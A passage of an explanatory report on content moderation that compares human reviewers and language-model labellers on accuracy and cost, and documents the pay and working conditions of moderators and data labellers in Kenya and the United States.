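Dividing reviewers by users gives misleading results. Meta lists 276 Portuguese-language reviewers for every million Facebook users in Portugal, but only 17 German-language reviewers for every million in Germany and Austria. The Portuguese and Spanish teams also handle content from outside the EU, so users in Portugal don't get 16 times as much attention. A further 4,600 reviewers around the world handle material that Meta considers independent of language, such as nudity.

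Small languages have few dedicated moderators. Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok had none for Maltese or Irish in the first half of 2024. A company can send posts in these languages to moderators who speak another language and use translation, but the Twitter audit suggests that local insults are hard to judge even for people who know the language.

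The disclosures on qualifications and training are vague. Meta reports that its reviewers come from different backgrounds and include experts in areas such as child safety and counterterrorism. It says they receive extensive training when they join and regular tests afterwards, and that those who assess allegedly illegal content get several weeks of training. The company doesn't give entry requirements, pass marks or the length of the guidelines, so an outsider can't tell how many reviewers resemble the experts Liu and colleagues describe.

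Both companies have since reduced their staff. According to the news site Social Media Today, TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its report for the first half of 2026, although the latter figure was slightly higher than in the previous report. The same site found that Meta's total fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report. In *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, the journalist Dan Israel (2026) links layoffs in Ireland and Spain both to AI and to the transfer of some work elsewhere. Counts by language don't show where the remaining reviewers are, which makes it hard to estimate how much the companies saved.

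Staff numbers are also a poor guide to how much people review. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. People were involved in the other 6.1 million or so, roughly 13 per moderator per working day, which would take 17 minutes at 80 seconds each. Moderators presumably spend most of their time on videos they leave online, on appeals and on checking automated decisions, but the headline figures cover only removals.

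### Whose errors the reports measure

EU rules require platforms to report the error rates of their automated systems, but the published figures include no comparable measure for human reviewers. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms reported accuracy (the share of all decisions that were correct), precision (the share of flagged items that broke the rules) and recall (the share of violations that the system caught).

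| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of violations in the sample that these figures imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

The last column is calculated from the other three, assuming each company measured all three on the same sample. It shows why the accuracy figures can't be compared. Facebook's system could miss almost half of all violations and its accuracy would still round up to 100%, because nearly everything in its sample was acceptable. TikTok's sample seems to have consisted almost entirely of violations, so every miss lowered its score. YouTube is more likely to have used an unusual counting method than to have systems that missed more than 998 of every 1,000 violations, as its recall figure literally implies.

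Companies can also choose which figure to publicise. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, TikTok announced that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct". This figure matches the system's precision, which does not reflect how many violations the system missed.

Trujillo and colleagues also found more basic faults. X listed more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators with no particular language and did not explain what they did. Pinterest gave no error rates by language, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave them by country instead. On 2 December 2026, platforms and national regulators met to discuss the reports at the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

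Meta's reversal rates have a different weakness, because they depend largely on who complains. Irish had no reviewers and one of the lowest rates, while Spanish had the most reviewers and one of the highest. The low Irish rate could mean that Facebook's software handles Irish well, or that few people appeal and nobody is available to notice the mistakes. Meta cautions that a reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong, and that some mistakes are never reversed.

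Appeals also succeed at very different rates. Facebook restored posts after 55% of complaints about removals for adult nudity, compared with 12% for hateful conduct, even though nudity is easier to define. The reason may be that software made 94% of the nudity removals, so an appeal may have been the first time a person saw the post. People had been involved in about half of the removals for hateful conduct, and a second reviewer who has learned the same guideline will often agree with the first, even when the first was wrong.

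All these error rates are measured against human labels, so they can change when people label differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* reported a rise in the prevalence of nudity and of violent content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta attributed the rise largely to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which had changed how reviewers labelled the samples, so users had not necessarily posted or seen more of this material. Meta did not publish its reviewers' agreement scores from before and after the change, which would have let outsiders judge whether the new labels were more consistent.

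### Moderation budgets and dataset budgets

A company's spending on moderation is a poor guide to what its datasets cost, because moderators often produce labels as a by-product of their work. At Meta, reviewers mark which policy a post breaks when they decide what to do with it, and the company trains its classifiers on these decisions. Suppose a reviewer earns $15 an hour, takes 60 seconds to decide and needs another five to mark the policy. The company could reasonably put the cost of the label at about two cents, counting only the time spent marking the policy, or about 27 cents, counting the decision as well.

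Meta sends posts to reviewers if users report them or if its software rates them as severe, likely to break a rule or likely to spread. The resulting labels are cheap, but they are unsuitable for measuring prevalence because this selection has the biases of targeted sampling described earlier. To measure prevalence, the company needs a separate sample that represents what users see, and it has to pay the full cost of reviewing those posts.

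Chen and colleagues explain that the model-generated labels in their system at TikTok do not by themselves trigger the removal of a video. A separate system, with its own reviews and appeals, handles removals. Their annotation budget is therefore closer to a dataset budget than to a moderation budget, but it also pays for labels on clickbait and on dull or silent videos, which would not belong in a safety dataset.

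TikTok's training sets allow a better estimate because each issue has between one and five million labelled videos. With one review per video at $15 an hour, reviewing the videos for one issue would cost between about $146,000 and $1.7 million, depending on the number of videos and the time spent on each. Dual review would at least double this. The estimate leaves out management, training, the outsourcing firm's profit and any psychological support, and actual wages may be quite different from $15.

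In Tonneau and colleagues' main simulation, human review of Twitter posts cost about $400 million a year, roughly a thousand times the most their annotators could have earned for labelling the dataset. A team can stop labelling once its dataset is large enough, but moderators have to review new posts every day.

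## Comparisons of human annotators with models that read the policy

Platforms now give part of this daily work to language models that receive the guideline in their instructions. The savings depend on the type of content, the price of the model and the mistakes a company will accept.

### How a model works through a guideline

The simplest method is to give the model the whole guideline and one item, and ask whether the item breaks any rules. Chen and colleagues found that this worked badly at TikTok, because models overlook details in a text of tens of thousands of words. They split each guideline into its sub-categories and asked the model a separate question about each. If any answer is yes, the video counts as a violation. Software can ask 17 questions at once, while an annotator would need far longer to consider them one by one.

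The engineers then gave the model precedents, which are example videos that experts have chosen and labelled. When the model is unsure, it can also look up an expanded definition, such as the nearly 1,000-word one for the "inverted V", or enlarge part of a video frame.

On issues that used to need one annotator, the company accepts the model's label if the model is confident. Otherwise, a person labels the video too, and a second person breaks the tie if the first disagrees with the model. On harder issues, the model replaces one of the two annotators.

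### Accuracy and savings at TikTok

Chen and colleagues measured the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of violations caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. With the whole guideline for sexually suggestive content, the model had 96.5% precision but only 22.1% recall, so its F1 was 36.0 out of 100. Splitting the guideline into 17 parts raised recall to 47.5% and lowered precision slightly, to 91.8%, which gave an F1 of 62.6.

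| Method | Sexually suggestive (17 parts) | Poor quality (4 parts) | Clickbait (12 parts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the whole guideline | 36.0 | 75.5 | 63.5 |
| Guideline split into parts | 62.6 | 81.9 | 67.9 |
| Precedents added | 74.9 | 85.0 | 69.3 |
| Other aids added | 76.5 | 86.1 | 71.5 |
| Classifier trained on human labels | 62.2 | 93.4 | 64.1 |
| Trained classifier, with the aided model for uncertain cases | 81.3 | 95.8 | 74.6 |

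Splitting can cause more false alarms, because each extra question is another chance to flag a harmless video. If each of 17 questions wrongly flagged 1% of harmless videos, and these mistakes were independent, the system would flag 16% of them. On clickbait, splitting lowered precision from 70.8% to 63.6%. It also lowered the share of all videos labelled correctly by a percentage point, even though F1 rose.

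TikTok's annotators had an F1 of 73.0 on sexually suggestive content, lower than the best combination's. But about half of the test videos were violations. If only 10% were, as in the company's training data, the combination's precision would fall from 88.5% to about 47%, and the annotators' precision would fall too.

Chen and colleagues define the labour saving as the largest share of videos the model can label without overall quality falling below that of human labelling alone. After the system went into use, human labour fell by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotional content.

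The saving in money is smaller because the model also costs something. If a human label costs 1 unit, a model on the company's own computers costs 0.068. For promotional content, people label 15% of the videos and the model labels 85%:

0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.068 = 0.208

The saving on promotional content is therefore 79%. The same calculation gives 48% for clickbait and 25% for sexually suggestive content. Commercial models cost 0.34 to 0.51 units per video, which would reduce the saving on promotional content to between 42% and 56%.

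This calculation includes the model's cost only for videos that people no longer label, but in the workflow described above, the model processes every video first. Including the cost for every video barely changes the saving on promotional content, which becomes 78%, but the saving on sexually suggestive content falls to 20% with the company's own model. A commercial model would cost more than it saved on sexually suggestive content, unless a cheaper classifier handled the easy videos first.

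The figure of 0.068 probably covers more than computing. The aided model needs 83.5 hours of processing time on high-end graphics chips to label 200,000 videos a day. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about an eighth of a cent per video, or 0.5% of the cost of a 25-cent human review. With all its aids, the model takes 10 to 30 seconds per video, while a person takes 35 to 80 seconds.

The 27% labour saving on sexually suggestive content is surprisingly small, since a system with an F1 of 81.3 could replace annotators with an F1 of 73.0 on every video and still improve the labels. The company probably calculated the saving for the trained classifier, which scored only 62.2, because the calculation relies on predicted probabilities and that classifier produces them. If so, the better system could save more.

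### Reviewers and models on the same items

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The researchers work at Zefr, which sells brand-safety services to help advertisers avoid appearing beside unsuitable videos. The videos were split equally among three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Reviewers watched at most the first minute of each video. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and software combined the answers into a label.

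| Labeller | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost of 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

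Human reviewers cost about 65 cents a video, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite costs less than two cents. The reviewers made roughly 40 mistakes and the model about 160, based on their precision and recall. Using the model would therefore save around $8 for each additional mistake. That saving is worthwhile if a mistake places a beer advertisement beside the wrong video, but probably not if it leaves a threat of violence online.

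Running a model on one's own computers can cost more than using one hosted elsewhere. Llama, the only model the researchers hosted themselves, cost the most and had the lowest F1 score. TikTok, by contrast, expected its own models to cost far less than commercial ones.

The comparison measured accuracy in a way that favours the reviewers. A senior colleague checked a sample of the reviewers' finished labels, while the models had to match labels that came from the reviewers' own process. The two exercises in ATBench showed that someone who checks an existing label tends to accept it when another would also be defensible. The models are also several generations old, so the gap in accuracy may have narrowed.

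Some of the models' mistakes came from single words. Two models classed a video about a "grass dealer", a lawn care company, as drug content, and all six did the same with a Japanese video about caffeine addiction. The reviewers also made mistakes. One failed to recognise a fictional serial killer whom every model identified, and the senior colleague corrected the label.

Pinterest compared several models with its non-expert reviewers on its golden set for adult content. Tian and colleagues report the results as percentage-point differences from a single reviewer.

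| Labeller | Violations caught | Acceptable items wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +4.0 | −2.8 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5, balanced instructions | +13.5 | +16.5 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5, instructions to limit false alarms | −10.3 | −0.5 | −6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced instructions | +22.5 | +47.7 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, balanced instructions | +22.6 | +57.2 | −2.7 |

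GPT-5 and the group of three reviewers have almost the same F1, but the group reduced both missed violations and false flags, while GPT-5 caught more violations by flagging much more content overall. Rewording GPT-5's instructions changed the share of violations it caught by almost 24 percentage points. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models are about as good as one non-expert but worse than the specialists.

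To measure prevalence, Pinterest has nevertheless replaced groups of three reviewers with a model. The model's labels cost less than a thirtieth as much and arrive ten times faster. False alarms matter greatly in this work because violations are rare. The figures above are less alarming because the golden set contains many edge cases, so mistakes on ordinary content should be less common, and because the systems Pinterest uses in practice combine several labellers. The company also tests the model on each new batch of expert labels and retests it on an old batch to detect technical faults.

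### Models built to follow any policy

General-purpose models are expensive to run on every post, and older safety classifiers are tied to a fixed list of harms. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a small model from the company Zentropi that classifies whether a text violates any written policy it is given. They trained it on contradictory examples, in which the same post appears many times with different policies and its label changes with the policy. The model would get many of these examples wrong if it relied on a general sense of what is offensive, so it has to learn to use the policy text.

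This method needs policies with very little ambiguity. To write them, the team asked one language model to reword a draft without changing its meaning. A second system then labelled the same posts under both wordings. People looked only at the posts whose labels differed, corrected those labels and revised the draft. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. They then wrote stricter and looser versions of each policy and, in some subjects, also made small changes, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups.

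CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o, a much larger model, on most of the team's tests. Its F1 score was 91% on hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, and 89% on sexual content, compared with 82%. The two tied at 88% on self-harm. Both did worst on harassment, where CoPE scored 73% and GPT-4o scored 30%. CoPE takes less than a fifth of a second per post and can run on a single graphics chip.

Most of these tests used labels from the same process that produced the training data, which gave CoPE an advantage. On a hate speech dataset that other researchers built, the two models tied at 84%. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested only English and avoided policies that require a judgement about an author's intentions. The landlord post discussed earlier depends on such a judgement. Consistent labels under two wordings show only that one system reads both the same way, and human annotators might still disagree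 about them.

Several companies now offer models of this kind. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025, in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It takes a policy in its instructions and writes out its reasoning before it gives a label. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) tests both versions alongside Mistral's Shieldstral, a newer model with 3 billion parameters. The paper's own model receives no policy text when it labels. Nvidia's model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), has a fast mode for screening and a slower one that explains which categories a text violated, so that an auditor can check the reasoning.

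Training a model for safety work doesn't guarantee that it will follow a new policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the specialised model Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 on random Bluesky posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model Meta built it from. Giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap.

The general models in those tests did benefit from a longer policy. With 242 words of label definitions, they flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. One open model's speed fell from 61 to 49 posts a minute with the full 3,014-word policy. That slowdown is small compared with the extra time Hou's annotators reported when using detailed criteria.

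These results and TikTok's suggest that models benefit from detail much as people do, until they start to overlook parts of the text. TikTok had to divide its guideline, but Bluesky's policy is short enough to use whole. Even so, two models that had to justify their decisions never cited about 40% of its 177 rules, though some of those rules may not have applied to any post in the test.

The same researchers tried giving models past decisions instead of the written policy. On random posts, the best F1 was 0.59 with past decisions and 0.60 with the policy, but using past decisions roughly tripled the cost and time for commercial models. TikTok's precedents were more useful because the model received them along with the relevant rule.

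### When the criterion changes

A model can agree with human labels without following the policy, because most harmful posts would break almost any policy. A better test is to change the rule and see whether the model's label changes with it. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models to judge the same texts by three criteria: whether the wording was offensive, whether the author's intention was harmful, and whether the text contained a usable method for causing harm.

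A question about how to kill someone without being caught expresses a harmful intention but contains no method. One of the open models, Llama 3.1, flagged it under both criteria. On a dataset of conversations with chatbots, the four models got both labels right in 6% to 17% of the cases where the correct labels for intention and method differed. Tossing a coin for each label would get both right 25% of the time. The models did worse because they tended to give the same answer for both. On the other three datasets, they got both right in 22% to 53% of such cases.

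Errors in the answer key may explain part of the failure. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each text on six features, then used a formula to turn the scores into labels. Five people checked only 200 examples, and their majority view matched the key 84% of the time for intention and 98% for method. They agreed with one another on intention only 71% of the time. Even so, errors in the key are unlikely to explain results below chance.

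Zhang and colleagues' findings weaken one of the main arguments for models, that a company can change its policy by editing a document. The edit takes seconds, while TikTok needs to retrain its annotators after every revision. But a company can't assume that a model's labels will follow the new text, so it needs new expert labels for cases where the old and new policies differ. Pinterest finds these cases by relabelling its golden set.

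### Performance on ordinary posts

Most of these tests used a far higher share of harmful material than a platform normally carries. Tonneau and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 on the random samples in their Twitter audit, where only 0.29% of tweets were hateful. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets only at very low precision, meaning that most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. They conclude that a platform relying on it alone would remove a lot of legitimate speech.

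GPT-5.1's instructions may have made its result worse. The annotators' definition covered direct attacks on protected groups and incitement to violence against them. The model's definition was broader. It included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group and listed further characteristics, such as age and serious disease, so some of the false alarms may have been correct under that definition. The model also didn't receive the annotators' full guideline, and the Bluesky results suggest that enforcement details would have reduced the number of flags.

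Even with better instructions, high precision would be hard to achieve because harmful posts are rare. On random Bluesky posts, of which 2.7% were harmful, Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 55% and a recall of 67%, and wrongly flagged about 1.5% of harmless posts. These figures are rough because the sample had only about 27 harmful posts. At a prevalence of 0.29%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 11%. To reach 80% precision at that prevalence while catching 90% of hateful tweets, a labeller could wrongly flag only about one harmless tweet in 1,500.

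A model with low precision cannot be left to act alone, but it can still save most of the labour. If, as in the earlier example, it catches 90% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it would flag about 52,500 tweets out of a million, and people would need to review only those. They would find 2,610 of the 2,900 hateful tweets with about a twentieth of the work of reviewing every tweet. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using AI to choose what people review and leaving the decisions to people.

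### Why copies of one model are not several people

Taking the majority label from three annotators improves accuracy only when they make different mistakes. If three people are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time. If a model with the same accuracy repeats its answers, the majority of three runs is still right only about 85% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that a second or third model usually gave the same label as the first, so TikTok uses people for the other votes and never lets models form a majority on their own.

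In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 label about 60,000 news comments twice to measure its consistency. The model changed only 2.4% of its flags, with a kappa of 0.93 between the two runs. For a model, a score that high shows only that the second run added almost no information, whereas in a team of people it would suggest a clear guideline and good training.

Haiku also systematically mistook the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. It called the comment "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same comment with "they" in place of "you". Of the comments that human raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those with four or more uses of it. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

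Using different models would not have solved the problem, because all seven that Yue and Vance tested made the same mistake to some degree, and a majority vote among them would have repeated it. The mistake also produced a false research finding. Replies deep in a conversation contain "you" more often, so toxicity appeared to rise as conversations went on when measured with Haiku's labels, whereas it fell slightly when measured with the human labels.

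Human reviewers also share mistakes, as Pinterest's groups of three probably did. But a company can recruit reviewers with different backgrounds and languages, who may disagree for informative reasons, and it can't get that kind of disagreement from copies of one model.

A small number of human labels can correct a model's estimates. Yue and Vance's method uses the model's scores to choose which comments people label, giving each comment a known chance of selection. It then uses the human labels to adjust the result for the whole collection. In a collection of 1.25 million comments, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out the false rise in toxicity.

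### The work left for people

People still write most policies, though software can help draft them. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a short human-written description of a subject, searches the web and organises what it finds into rules. In several subject areas, models using its drafts did about as well as models using sections written by experts. A person still has to decide whether the rules are the ones the platform wants.

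Experts also supply the labels that the rest of the process depends on. They maintain the golden set at Pinterest and choose the precedents at TikTok. TikTok needed only 96 precedents for sexually suggestive content, 40 for clickbait and 12 for poor-quality videos, and it can reuse them. However, its best results also relied on a classifier trained on millions of ordinary human labels. The system in *Case as Judge* can adopt a new policy without retraining, but its developers first had to train it on 100,000 annotated posts.

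TikTok's quality assurance staff still audit the labels that the model produces alone, at the same rate as human ones. A separate check by language, which required reliable labels for each language, found that the model wrongly flagged 13.2% of acceptable videos in the language group where it did worst, compared with 8.6% overall.

Annotators still have to decide the cases that are hard for the model. Chen and colleagues expect automation to reduce annotators' exposure to distressing material, and Chakrabarti and colleagues predict something similar, but neither group measured the effect. The total amount that people see should fall, but each annotator's exposure depends on which items the model takes over and how many annotators the company keeps.

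The savings TikTok reported could change the mix of videos that people label. Suppose a team labels 1,000 videos for each of the three issues. With those savings, people would still label 730 videos for sexually suggestive content, 480 for clickbait and 150 for promotional content. Sexually suggestive content would rise from a third of their work to 54%. If the company cut the team in proportion to the workload, each remaining annotator would see about 60% more of it per day than before.

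Sorting by risk can concentrate harmful material much more. In the Twitter audit, about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that classifiers scored highest, so someone who reviewed only those tweets would see hate speech about 16 times as often as someone who reviewed a random sample. Among the top 0.5%, an average of 38% of the tweets were abusive or profane but did not break the hate speech policy.

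Letting the model also decide the clearest violations has an opposite effect. The worst threats and most explicit images might never reach a person, and annotators would mainly see ambiguous material, which is often less graphic but takes more thought. A company could test this by recording the severity of what each annotator sees per hour, before and after it introduces a model. Counting human reviews alone could miss a rise in severity per hour, because the total number of reviews may fall at the same time.

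## Reports and lawsuits about pay and working conditions

Most of the cost examples so far assume a wage of $15 an hour. One AI company agreed to pay an outsourcing firm nearly that much for labelled text, but the labellers took home $2 an hour or less. Outsourcing firms rarely publish their contracts, so evidence about pay and conditions comes mainly from journalists, unions and court papers.

### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

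Perrigo (2023) gave the most detailed account of such a contract in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation published by TIME magazine. He interviewed four Sama employees and examined hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips.

From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama's workers in Kenya for labelling. It used the labels to build a tool for detecting toxic text, which later became part of ChatGPT. Some passages described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide or torture in graphic detail. About three dozen people worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

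OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, received a basic salary of about $170 a month, a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for accuracy and speed. After tax, they earned $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama disputed several of Perrigo's findings.

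| | Workers and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour, all grades | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers had access only to group sessions | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

Perrigo's pay figures have better support than Sama's, because he saw payslips and Sama declined to specify which jobs paid near the top of its range. The quota is harder to settle, because three workers gave one figure and Sama gave another. OpenAI put the total value of the contracts at about $150,000, which would buy 12,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. In that time, workers would produce about 93,000 labels at Sama's quota, or at least 200,000 at the quota the workers reported. A total of tens of thousands of passages would be consistent with Sama's quota if each passage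 received one label, and with the workers' quota if each received several.

The difference matters because the passages ranged from around 100 words to well over 1,000, and reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes. A quota of 250 passages leaves just over two minutes for each one, a quota of 150 leaves 3.6 minutes, and Sama's quota leaves nearly eight. Sama's quota also implies that OpenAI paid about $1.61 per label, compared with 45 to 75 cents at the workers' quota.

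Sama said the $12.50 also covered its infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. Still, a junior labeller's take-home pay was only about 11% of the contract rate. Doubling that pay would have raised the rate to about $14, ignoring tax, so low wages saved OpenAI much less than the gap between $1.44 and $12.50 might suggest.

OpenAI told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse material without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure. All four interviewees described lasting mental scars from the work and said counselling was scarce because of pressure to be more productive. Four out of three dozen workers are too few to show how common such harm was.

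In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. According to Sama, OpenAI sent additional instructions that mentioned illegal categories only after the work had begun. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and denied ever wanting images of child sexual abuse. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, ending the contracts eight months early. Most of the text labellers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, which had been 29% of their basic salary and bonus combined, and some lost their jobs.

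In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop content moderation and focus on labelling images and video for computer vision. Its staff still seem to have been exposed to harmful material. In February 2026, according to a BBC report on MyJoyOnline, Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers that they had watched footage from Meta's smart glasses that showed users going to the toilet or having sex.

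Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months later. In Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama said it had tried to keep the work. Meta said it ended the contract because Sama did not meet its standards, which Sama rejects. A Kenyan workers' organisation alleges that Meta was reacting to the staff's disclosures, which Meta had not addressed. The timing is consistent with either explanation.

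### Data workers in the United States

Low and irregular pay also occurs outside Kenya. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), a union for workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the union released in September 2025. The union belongs to the Communications Workers of America.

The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. But 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone with the median pay and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would average $11.76 an hour over all 37 hours.

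Respondents also reported problems that affect the quality of labels as well as working conditions. Eighty-seven percent regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Many had an official time estimate for each task, and more than half of them thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. The report also covers unpaid training and unclear evaluation criteria. Only 23% of respondents had health insurance through their employer, and the researchers conclude that access to mental health support was limited or absent.

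These percentages describe the respondents, not all US data workers. Participation was voluntary, and TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* tells readers in its introduction that the results will support organisations trying to build worker power. People with grievances are more likely to spend ten minutes on such a questionnaire. The survey also covered data workers in general, including people who rate Google's search results, so it can't show whether those who label harmful content fare better or worse.

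In another survey, described by UCLA Anderson Review, only one in five crowd workers rated Mechanical Turk as somewhat or very unfair. About 60% of participants used such work to supplement another job, so low or irregular pay may have mattered less to them than to people who depend on it. Unpaid time was an issue in both surveys, and in this one the time workers spent looking for tasks was strongly associated with their satisfaction.

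Pay varies enormously even within one company. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP article published in Dawn, reports that Outlier, a subsidiary of the labelling company Scale AI, advertises $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology. It also reports that another subsidiary, Remotasks, pays around one cent for tasks that can take several hours. Scale AI replied that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. The reported Remotasks pay and Scale AI's reply can't both be true of the same tasks, and records of the time and pay for each task would show which is right.

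### Workers' organisations and testimony in Kenya

Kenyan workers have begun to organise. More than 150 people who moderated content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed a union in May 2023, according to *Kenya*, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's timeline of their dispute with Meta. Annotators have a separate group, the Data Labelers Association, which by October 2025 had about 800 members and was preparing a code of conduct for the major labelling platforms. Its vice-president told AFP that he had to zoom in on dead people's wounds to outline them, and that he had no mental health support.

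In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed the association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia. For months, Asia spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job in which he exchanged sexual messages with customers under various personas. He described insomnia, post-traumatic stress and damage to his marriage. He has published his own account through the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers document their working conditions.

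Asia's testimony is valuable because it describes tasks that companies seldom disclose. But he held two distressing jobs at once, so readers can't tell from his account which effects came from annotation and which from the messaging work. He also speaks for an organisation that campaigns for better pay, mental health services and an end to strict secrecy agreements. His role there is a reason to look for documents that support his claims, as Perrigo did with payslips, but not to dismiss them.

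### How detailed guidelines affect workers

Long guidelines take time to learn, and annotators aren't always paid for that time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that time spent on training and in meetings at Outlier was mostly unpaid. The researchers contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50 who worked for Outlier or its competitors.

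Suppose an annotator earns $15 an hour but isn't paid for the two hours it takes to read a 30,000-word guideline. The annotator effectively earns $14.71 an hour if the project provides 100 hours of paid work, and $12.50 if it provides ten. Under the cost formula given earlier, a company that pays for training has a reason to keep its guideline short. Unpaid reading removes that reason, because the annotators bear the cost of every added page. They would bear it again with each monthly revision.

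Guidelines also leave some cases unclear. One Sama worker had to label a story in which a rape victim later appears to consent. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether this counted as sexual violence, and Perrigo found no reply in the document where she asked. An annotator in her position can wait for an answer and work more slowly, or guess and risk an error. Sama's commission depended on both speed and accuracy, so either choice could reduce her pay.

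A fixed time limit makes detailed rules harder to follow. Drawing on court records and workers' accounts, Odongo (2026) reports in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* that moderators at Sama at first had 70 seconds to review an item, find any violations and apply the labels, and later had 50 seconds. At that pace, a moderator reviews 72 items an hour instead of 51. With the same hourly wage, the labour cost per item falls by 29%, but each moderator has 40% more items to review. Hou's annotators, by contrast, reported needing much more time when they applied detailed criteria.

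Annotators judged by accuracy scores can lose their jobs because of an unclear rule. Suppose a company checks 20 of each annotator's labels a month and dismisses anyone who matches the golden set on fewer than 17. An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a 13% chance of failing each month, and an 82% chance of failing at least once in a year. If an ambiguous policy revision reduces that person's accuracy to 80%, the monthly chance of failing rises to 59%. Checking more labels would make a careful annotator less likely to fail by chance, but it wouldn't correct for mistakes in the golden set.

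These numbers are invented, and there is less evidence that companies dismiss people in this way than there is about pay. Perrigo documents that Sama paid commission for accuracy and speed. The US survey report discusses loss of access to work and unclear evaluation separately. Workers who faced both would be unable to tell what they must do to keep their jobs.

Odongo writes that secrecy agreements keep many moderators from seeking appropriate care, because they aren't allowed to tell a therapist what is causing their symptoms. A counselling psychologist he interviewed said the agreements also isolate moderators from family and friends. Sama did not respond to his questions.

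Neither Odongo nor the newspaper's earlier court report quotes a clause that mentions therapists. Both quote an internal email, but it only tells staff not to answer journalists and to report any approach to a manager. But a worker who believes the agreement covers medical conversations will stay silent even if a court would disagree. A company could remove the doubt by stating in the contract that employees may speak freely to doctors, therapists and lawyers.

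### The lawsuits

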